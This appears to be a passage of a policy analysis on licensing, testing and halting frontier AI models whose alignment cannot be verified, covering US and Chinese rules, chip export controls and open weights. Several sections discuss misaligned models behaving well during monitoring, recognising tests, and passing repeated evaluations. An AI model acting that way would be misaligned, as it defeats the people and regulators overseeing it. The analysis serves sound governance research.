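An unverifiable model that had done well in testing would probably fall into the notable uncertainty category, so it would go on sale. After perhaps 12 months of monitoring without clear evidence of severe risk, officials could reclassify it as posing no severe risk. This makes sense for detecting dangerous abilities, because users gradually discover what a model can do, but less sense for detecting misalignment, since a misaligned model could behave well for the whole year.

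*Certified Safe* (2024) describes a stricter process, based on how the Federal Aviation Administration approves new aircraft designs:

1. Before training a large model, the developer applies for permission, giving a timeline, estimates of the model's future capabilities and its security measures.
2. During training, the regulator lists the requirements for release, and the developer plans an experiment to demonstrate that the model meets each one.
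3. After training, the developer carries out the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model meets every requirement, the regulator issues a document that sets the conditions of use and the safety measures that must continue after release.

Setting the requirements in advance makes it harder to relax them for a finished model that everyone wants. But *Certified Safe* counts writing a complete list of requirements and finding reliable experiments to test them among the major unsolved challenges. Officials could easily require that a model be aligned, but no developer could yet design an experiment to show that it is.

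Other proposals would introduce approval gradually. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would first have companies notify the government before large training runs. Regulators might later require a safety case for each run, and eventually approve runs in advance, as they do with rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. Refusing a training run costs less than refusing a finished product, but officials would have to rely on forecasts of what the model would be like.

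The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill by senators Hawley and Blumenthal, addresses misalignment unusually directly. Government testers would look for "scheming behavior", which includes a model hiding its true capabilities and objectives. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request, and would pay at least $1 million a day for deploying without taking part. However, they would not have to pass the tests, so a developer could cooperate fully, receive a terrible report and still release the model. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, still calls the bill an exciting step because it would give the government an institution to build on. The bill would also require the Energy Department to recommend a permanent system, including licensing requirements,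 within 360 days.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would make testing by CAISI mandatory before release but would not let the agency "approve or block deployments". If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could deploy without penalty. Fatima Khan (2026), in a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that the requirement would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with testing. Congress removed a similar default from American drug law in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster.

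Anthropic wants officials to have the power to block models, but its framework limits when they could use it. Anthropic (2026) lists four grounds for action: missing reports or evaluations, an unqualified or biased evaluator, an evaluator with too little time or access, and a finding of significant catastrophic risk. One optional safeguard would forbid officials from acting on their own assessment of the risk. If an evaluator reported that nobody could tell whether a model was aligned, officials might have no grounds to stop it. The evaluator could argue that a powerful model of unknown alignment is itself a significant risk, but whether that argument succeeded would depend largely on how legislators defined "significant catastrophic risk".

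ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* objected that no law or proposal required a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. The MONITOR Act has since come closer by requiring approval before release, but the law would still need a standard for models whose alignment nobody can verify.

### Licensing on the strength of an argument

A regulator could require a safety case as a condition of approval. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965 and notes that developers of cars, healthcare systems and high-rise buildings now use them too. Unlike a fixed list of tests, a safety case can address a particular model's dangers and change as people learn more about the model.

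But a safety case can become a formality. In 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had failed to identify the danger properly. In 2009 an inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because the type had flown for 30 years. A reviewer who has used a well-behaved model every day for months could easily make the same mistake.

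Regulators could judge the company as well as the model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that frontier AI laws should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. One practical reason, given in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, is that the frontier moves so quickly that any definition of a frontier model soon becomes outdated, whereas companies last longer. Caputo (2025) sees increasing evidence that developers are moving away from the scale of initial training as their main source of progress, so definitions based on it may become outdated especially quickly.

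Neither proposal is for a licensing system, but governments already license companies in banking. A licence for an AI company could cover its internal models and research practices, which approval at release would not. Officials who could not verify a model's aims could still check whether the company had ignored warnings from its staff or hidden bad test results. That would make carelessness less likely, though a careful company can still build a misaligned model. Revoking the licence would also be drastic if hospitals, banks and the armed forces relied on the company.

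### What other approvers measure

| Product | What the approver examines | Why the results apply to ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | Benefits and side effects in trials | Later patients' bodies respond in much the same way |
| Aircraft | Strength, handling and the effects of failures | Each aircraft follows the approved design and obeys the same physics |
| Nuclear plant | How the plant would cope with a range of possible accidents | Engineers largely understand how the parts fail |
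| Frontier model | Abilities and behaviour on sample tasks | The model may behave the same way, but nobody can yet show that it will |

Aircraft regulators aim for any one system to fail catastrophically less than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers calculate this rate from the failure rates of the parts, since nobody tests an aircraft for that long. If two independent systems each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion. Nobody can divide a frontier model into well-understood parts the same way. Adding a second model as a monitor may help, but if both have learned the same flaw, their failures are not independent and the calculation does not hold.

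Drug regulators depend less on understanding the mechanism. Doctors have prescribed lithium for decades without knowing exactly how it works, because trials showed that it helped patients. Strong trial results could in principle also justify approving an AI model that nobody understands. But an AI model, unlike a drug, might detect that it is in a trial and behave differently. Drug candidates also usually take 7 to 8 years to pass through the regulatory pipeline, according to Amodei, and most AI models would be obsolete by then.

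Regulators have dealt with a product that could detect when it was being tested. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that turned on the full pollution controls when it detected an emissions test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. US officials had certified the cars for years before researchers at West Virginia University measured their emissions during ordinary driving. Regulators later used road tests more.

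Road tests caught Volkswagen because its cars polluted constantly and any ordinary journey could expose them, but a misaligned model might misbehave only in a rare situation or once it had enough power. Volkswagen's engineers also wrote the deceptive software deliberately, and investigators could look for it in the code, whereas a model could learn to behave differently under test without anyone intending it, and its weights contain no readable instruction to find.

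### China's approval system for chatbots

China already has a working approval system for AI. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the public have had to pass a security assessment and file with the authorities if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, oversees the system. In practice, a company cannot launch a public chatbot until the regulator accepts its filing. The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024.

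A technical standard published in February 2024, which later became the basis of a national standard, lists 31 risks. They include content that challenges state power or "core socialist values", discrimination, theft of trade secrets, violations of personal rights, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. The company tests its model on at least 1,000 questions drawn at random from a larger set, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a sample of permitted ones. The limit on refusing permitted questions is sensible, because a model that answered nothing would otherwise pass.

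The standard includes a brief instruction for companies to pay attention to AI that might deceive people or copy itself, but its numerical tests do not measure either. The tests would also be poor at finding rare failures. A model that failed catastrophically in one situation out of 10,000 would have about a 90% chance of answering 1,000 randomly chosen questions without failing (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰). Even if the failure did appear, the model could still pass, because the standard allows up to 100 unacceptable answers.

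The rules exempt AI that companies do not offer to the Chinese public, so a developer can use a powerful model internally without filing. Still, the Chinese system shows that a government can make hundreds of AI services wait for approval without crippling the industry, since Moonshot and other Chinese developers have nearly caught up with American ones. But the Chinese government chose a standard that companies can meet, so the system is much weaker evidence that a government would keep enforcing a standard that every model failed.

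### The same licence after a worse test

Suppose developers submit 100 models, of which 10 are dangerous. A test catches 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly fails 10% of the safe ones. Later, models become better at recognising the test, and it catches only 30% of the dangerous ones.

| | No test | Test catches 80% | Test catches 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models approved | 10 | 2 | 7 |
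| Safe models approved | 90 | 81 | 81 |
| All approved models | 100 | 83 | 88 |
| Share of approved models that are dangerous | 10% | 2.4% | 8.0% |

An approved model is more than three times as likely to be dangerous after the test gets worse, but it gets the same licence. Officials would see only that the approval rate had risen from 83% to 88%, and might conclude that developers had become more careful.

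Repeated attempts would weaken the test further. If a developer could submit each model three times, and the better test had an independent 80% chance of catching a dangerous model each time, a dangerous model would have a 49% chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.8³). About five of the ten dangerous models would get through instead of two. In practice, the results would not be fully independent, but the developer could also train the model until it stopped showing the behaviour that made it fail. The authority would therefore need to know about failed attempts, including private ones, and what the developer changed after each.

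### False assurance and misdirected effort

Even the weaker test keeps three of the ten dangerous models off the market, but licensing could still do more harm than doing nothing if customers trust licensed models too much. A bank that would have kept an unlicensed model away from its payment system might let a licensed one in. Total harm would rise if the average harm from each of the seven dangerous models still in use went up by more than 43% (10 ÷ 7 = 1.43), so false assurance is a serious objection to licensing with a poor test. It is a much weaker objection with the better test, because the average harm would have to rise more than fivefold.

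The authority could reduce the problem by stating on each licence what the developer had shown and what remained unknown. For example, it might certify that a model could not help a novice make a biological weapon, but state that nobody had established whether the model was aligned. Some customers would ignore the warning, but insurers and hospital managers might take it seriously.

Licensing could also distract safety researchers. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, an online post, argues this through a short story about Alice, who works on safety at an AI company. She thinks her team has not fully explored a new model's capabilities, but regulators will not approve it until she fixes its trouble recognising people with facial tattoos or partly shaved heads. Her manager orders her to work only on that. The regulations predate a major technical advance, and everyone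 in the story knows they are out of date.

The post presents its stories as illustrations of patterns, not forecasts, so they give little evidence of how often this would happen. The mechanism is plausible, though, because reviewers tend to ask for what they know how to check. Safety cases would help by letting Alice explain why the capabilities matter more than the tattoos. A reviewer would still need enough expertise, and enough freedom to depart from the law's wording, to agree with her.

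Delay also does harm. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* notes that the FDA approved propranolol, a heart drug, three years after it became available in Europe, and didn't approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The article cites estimates that this and related delays caused thousands of deaths a year. In the worked example, nine safe models fail the test, and one of them might have helped researchers find a treatment. But a bad drug mostly harms the people who take it, whereas a misaligned model could harm everyone, so it may be reasonable to accept more delay for AI.

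The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) makes a stronger claim in its title. Whether approval would improve safety depends on how good the test is and how customers respond to the licence. A test that can't distinguish dangerous models from safe ones would indeed cause delay without improving safety.

### Large firms and political favourites

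Developers with lawyers and former officials on their staff would find it easier to get a licence. In another of the post's stories, regulators refuse computing power for a harmless experiment in interpretability (the study of how models work inside) while approving large projects by defence contractors, whose applications fit the required format. In a third, licensing drives powerful open-source models off the market and a few companies come to dominate the economy.

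Many proposals exempt small developers, but a start-up would face the requirements once it became a frontier developer. Khan compares them to a tollbooth. The fee need not be high, because at 80 person-weeks per review and $300,000 a year per reviewer, each review would cost the government about $530,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of training a frontier model. Preparing the application and waiting for a decision would probably cost a start-up more than the fee. *Frontier AI Regulation* suggests subsidies for smaller organisations, which could cover the preparation but not the wait.

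Political favouritism is harder to prevent. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, expects an FDA-style regulator for AI to punish companies the government dislikes, and considers the risk especially high because AI produces speech. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes this plausible. But the United States already has de facto licensing, and ARI (2026) reported in August that the administration was regularly blocking releases on unspecified criteria. A law with published standards and a right of appeal might give officials less room for favouritism than they have now.

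A law requiring proof of alignment could undo that protection, because nobody has such proof. Officials would have to refuse every model or make exceptions, and they could make exceptions for their friends. Anthropic's framework limits this danger by letting officials act only on listed violations and requiring them to treat equally capable models the same, but those limits also make it harder to refuse a model for lack of proof. An authority could instead publish one set of restrictions for all unverified models, such as a ban on controlling critical infrastructure. It would then have less discretion but could still treat missing evidence as a reason for caution.

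### Approval in stages

An authority could license a model in stages, first for a few thousand closely monitored customers, then for more people and riskier uses. If the model misbehaved at random once in 100,000 uses, a trial covering a million uses would almost certainly include at least one failure, though monitors would still have to notice it.

*Frontier AI Regulation* recommends lighter risk assessments about every three months after release and before large updates. Developers should be able to withdraw a model quickly, and should avoid uses where sudden withdrawal would be dangerous. For example, a model would be very difficult to recall if a hospital could not treat patients without it. The paper also suggests avoiding large jumps in capability between models, so that experience with one is a better guide to the next.

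These measures work best against failures that appear at random or soon after release. A model that behaved well until it had wide access would pass every stage. CFG also warns that future AI agents may keep learning after release, so the model in use might gradually diverge from the one officials approved.

Licences could also expire. If each lasted six months, say, developers would then have to make their case again, using whatever tests researchers had invented in the meantime. A year without incidents might be enough to clear a model under the 2023 proposal, but it would not be enough if licences expired. Expiry would do little, however, about copies of an open-weight model.

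## Whether one government's order would be enough

A licensing law binds only the developers that a government can punish, and it cannot retrieve copies of a model from other people's computers. So a government with the knowledge, power and will to act against an unverifiable system might still be unable to stop its deployment everywhere. How much this matters depends on where the leading systems run and how soon a developer elsewhere could offer something as good.

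### Servers and copies

When a model runs only on computers that its developer controls, a government with authority over the developer can have the model switched off worldwide. A US directive about foreign users took Anthropic's models offline worldwide in this way in June 2026.

A developer loses control of a model once it publishes the weights. A government can order the developer to take down its own download page, but people who have saved the files can keep running them, alter them and pass them on.

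Running a large model requires suitable hardware. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has more than 2 trillion parameters, according to Rong Zhihui (2026) in the Chinese magazine *Nanfengchuang*. Even at half a byte each, 2 trillion parameters take up about 1,000 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip, holds 141 gigabytes, so running the model requires at least eight of them, the number in an ordinary AI server. Few people own such a server, but a company can rent one by the hour.

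A government could order cloud companies in its territory to stop hosting a published model. Most hospitals and banks would then stop using it, but a determined user could still run it by buying a server or renting one abroad. This partial recall might be enough if the danger grew with the number of users, but it would achieve little if a single copy could cause a catastrophe or spread itself to other machines.

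Before an open model is published, only its developer has the weights, so an order can stop it as completely as a closed one. An order can't do that once others have copied the weights, which makes advance review more valuable for open models than for closed ones.

### What the US framework leaves out

The Trump administration's August 2026 review framework exempts open models, and Axios reported that it explicitly disclaims any restriction on them after release.

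The White House had not explained the exclusion when Tech Brew covered it that week, so the available explanations are outsiders' guesses. TechCentral.ie thought the aim was probably to help the United States compete with China. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, suggested in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* that officials fear domination by a few closed companies more than they fear Chinese models. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy argued that the framework was never suited to Chinese models because it is a way for developers to cooperate with the government before release, and that officials are dealing separately with who may use those models.

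Hoefer's explanation accounts for Kimi K3 but not for an open model from an American company. That company could submit its model for review as easily as OpenAI submits a closed one.

Supporters of open models also think that publishing them makes AI safer. In August Microsoft (2026) published an open letter arguing that people who defend computer systems need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Outside researchers can also examine a published model for faults. These are good arguments about hacking, because a defender who finds a software flaw can fix it. They are weaker for misalignment, because although researchers might well discover that a published model was misaligned, nobody could then withdraw it.

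Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that US rules penalising open models would cede leadership in them to other countries, though China arguably leads already. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) points out that the US framework seems to exempt the models that worry Washington most, the releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot that keep landing "uncomfortably close to the American frontier".

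### How far the others trail

The Center for American Progress says OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have a clear lead, and all three are under US jurisdiction. A US order could therefore cover most of the world's leading AI systems while that lead lasts.

The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. Kimi K3 had a shorter lag, largely catching up with Fable 5 within about six weeks of Fable's launch and about three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. But American developers have since released stronger models and reportedly have unreleased ones that are stronger still, so the gap between Chinese models and the best American ones is larger than public releases show. At the pace of progress METR estimates, a model three months ahead has a time horizon 1.8 times as long, and a model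 seven months ahead has one almost four times as long.

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States also hosted about 75% of the capacity of known AI supercomputers, and China 15%. In November 2026 it reported that Huawei's Horinger site, one of China's largest AI data centres, had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) credits US chip controls with helping to keep American companies ahead, though Chinese rivals are finding workarounds.

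Running a finished model takes much less computing power than training one. DeepSeek said Huawei's chips already handle substantial live traffic for one of its models, TechNode reported in December. China could therefore keep running AI models even if it were cut off from American chips.

US officials could still restrict Chinese models at home. Axios reports that in 2025 they considered requiring American companies that host these models to guarantee security and accept liability for breaches. They also weighed using the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to deal with. Such measures would reduce use of the models in the United States, but the models would stay available in Brazil and China.

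### Chips and rented computing

American rules on chips reach further than rules on models because the most advanced AI chips depend on American technology, but the policy has not been consistent. In January 2026 BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, began deciding case by case whether to license sales to China of chips such as the H200, instead of presuming it would refuse, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. In May it confirmed that sellers need a licence to supply advanced chips to the foreign offices of companies headquartered in China, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains.

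Chinese developers could still rent chips from data centres in other countries. BIS (2026) said its November rule on remote access was meant to stop such arrangements from getting around existing restrictions. The rule requires a licence above 12 million points of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Morrison Foerster notes that this limit covers a single data centre or several linked ones.

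An H200 scores about 15,800 points, so the limit equals about 760 of them. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations on that many chips would take about five to ten years. But the same chips could run about 95 copies of Kimi K3, each serving many users at once, and a developer could put more copies in unlinked data centres. The rule should therefore slow the development of new Chinese models much more than the deployment of finished ones.

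Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. That would lengthen the American lead, and so extend the period in which a stop by the United States alone could work.

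Chip licences can also carry conditions. The January policy already requires third-party testing in the United States and safeguards against remote access. BIS could try adding a condition that the buyer switch off any model that a regulator had ordered off the market. This would be a new use of the licences, and compliance would be hard to check from Washington.

### China's draft controls

On 16 October China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the country's science ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The public had until 15 November to comment. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or let a foreign owner take control of it.

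The draft would ban exports of models trained on what the government calls core data, and of high-performance agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or central government work. According to Rong, a model would need a licence if it took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked among the world's ten most capable models. Rong checked four Chinese models against these limits.

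| Model | Parameters | Published weights? | Likely effect of the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | More than 2 trillion | Yes | Published version exempt |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | More than 2 trillion | Yes | Published version exempt |
| ERNIE 5.0 (Baidu) | More than 2 trillion | No | Export licence needed |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | Yes | In the top ten, but published version exempt |

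The exemption covers technology that is already public. A ministry spokesperson said that a company would need a licence to publish a new model above the limits, but that the ministry would grant it automatically, almost as soon as the company applied (Xie and Huang, 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, for the state news agency Xinhua). *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reported, citing an account affiliated with the state broadcaster, that within a week of the announcement DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and obtained the right to publish models and license them abroad.

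China would thus have an official step before publication, which the US framework lacks for open models, but it plans to let most releases proceed. The spokesperson said that the controls should help keep AI under human control, and that China wants to work with other countries on the risk of losing that control. But the rules govern who receives the technology. They would not restrict its use inside China, and foreigners could still use a restricted model through an app or website. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the state newspaper Global Times, presents the aim as preventing an outflow of core technologies.

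Controls that governments adopt to compete with each other could still make it easier to stop deployment later. If Beijing kept the weights of its strongest models at home, it could order companies to switch off the servers that hold them. Ending automatic approval for open releases would have the same effect.

### Moving the company or the model

A developer facing a government order to stop might try to move to another country. The best recent test is the case of Manus, a Chinese company whose AI agent drew worldwide attention in spring 2025. That summer it moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore, and in December Meta announced it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese ministries began investigating within two weeks. In April 2026 the Chinese government prohibited the purchase, and in August Manus announced that the deal was over.

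Rong presents this case as a success for Chinese control over technology. Beijing blocked a sale after the company had moved, but its order concerned ownership, and Manus continued to operate from Singapore. An order to withdraw a product would have been a harder test of that control.

American developers would find it difficult to move their data centres, and the November rule gives them a reason to keep their headquarters in the United States. The rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts qualifying buyers with US headquarters. A developer that moved its headquarters to Singapore could lose that exemption when it needed new chips.

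The weights are much easier to move. A 1,000-gigabyte model takes about 13 minutes to send abroad at 10 gigabits a second. Because BIS has dropped its export category for weights, officials would have to send the developer a private letter beforehand to restrict the transfer. No leading American developer is known to have moved a model abroad to escape a restriction.

### Users abroad and staff inside

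If a government blocks a service only on its own territory, users can get around the block by connecting through another country. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that when Italy stopped ChatGPT in 2023, Italian programmers' output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. They also found that the use of tools for getting round blocks increased. Users could get around the EU's recall power in the same way if a developer withdrew a model from Europe but kept it running elsewhere. Connecting through another country would not work if the developer's own government had the servers switched off.

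A developer's staff can still use a model after its customers lose access. The June directive barred Anthropic's foreign employees, but not its American ones, from its models. This gap may be the largest today in terms of capability, since OpenAI and Anthropic both reportedly have models far more powerful than their public ones. It is also the easiest for one government to close, because the staff and much of the hardware are within its jurisdiction. To close it, the US government mainly needs a law that clearly covers internal use, which the FRONTIER Act would provide, and a reliable way to learn what developers have built.

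### What a few governments could do together

The United States and China have authority over nearly every developer near the frontier. The supply of advanced chips is also concentrated. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. If they agreed, a handful of governments could therefore limit the training of new frontier models almost everywhere.

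Such a group could build the Off Switch for AI that Barnett and Scher want, including ways to monitor computing power. They also describe a more hostile arrangement where countries slow AI development by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. Either approach requires governments to see what their rivals are doing. They can do this while frontier training takes many thousands of chips, but an inspector who could find a training run that large might easily miss eight chips running a copied model. An agreement would therefore work best before anyone published the model's weights.

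The United States and China have very few written agreements on AI. At a meeting in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House. AsiaOne reported that the two countries set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents in September 2026. A channel could help one government warn the other about a dangerous model, but it doesn't commit either to stopping one.

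Officials claimed more after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that November. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump mentioned agreement on some "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. None of these remarks mentions delaying or withdrawing a commercial model.

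### How long a stop by one country would work

Suppose the United States alone stopped all new frontier models, its developers obeyed, and Chinese developers carried on as before. If they were seven months behind, customers anywhere would wait about seven months for an equivalent of the stopped models. That delay would last through a three-month stop, but only 29% of a two-year one. With a three-month lag, it would last through only 13% of a two-year stop. A stop by the United States alone would cover most of the leading systems for some months, and after that it would mainly move deployment elsewhere.

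This limitation is serious for unverifiable systems because a ban on them would have to last until someone found a way to verify alignment. Barnett and Scher think the necessary understanding could take decades of research. A few months might still help if governments used them to negotiate with one another.

The lag might also change during the stop. US officials accuse Chinese companies of distilling American models, and a stop would leave those companies nothing new to copy. But customers who switched to Chinese models would bring Chinese developers money and data.

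A government's ban on an American model would still succeed if users switched to Kimi K3, provided officials only wanted to stop one model they knew to be dangerous. Kimi K3 is a different system and may be aligned even if the American one was not. But its alignment is no better established, so the ban would fail if officials wanted to keep every unverifiable system out of use.

The June recall is weak evidence of how many customers would switch, because Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stayed on sale. After a broader stop, cloud companies' records could show how many customers had moved to Chinese models and how many had kept an older American one. Testers can measure how far Chinese models lag behind American ones before any stop, by giving each new model the same tests of hacking and long unsupervised work. If the lag grows after February, when existing data centres must comply with the remote-computing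 rule, the United States will have a better case for acting alone.

Much also depends on whether China would hold back its own models. Some evidence suggests it might. Reuters reported in July that Chinese authorities had discussed restricting overseas access to the country's most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI. China also grounded the 737 MAX before the United States did, though that was an American product. American officials would have good reason to expect that China might match a stop if its commerce ministry refused to let a Chinese company publish a model because of what the model might do. But if the ministry keeps approving open releases within days, they should expect Chinese models to replace any they take off the market.
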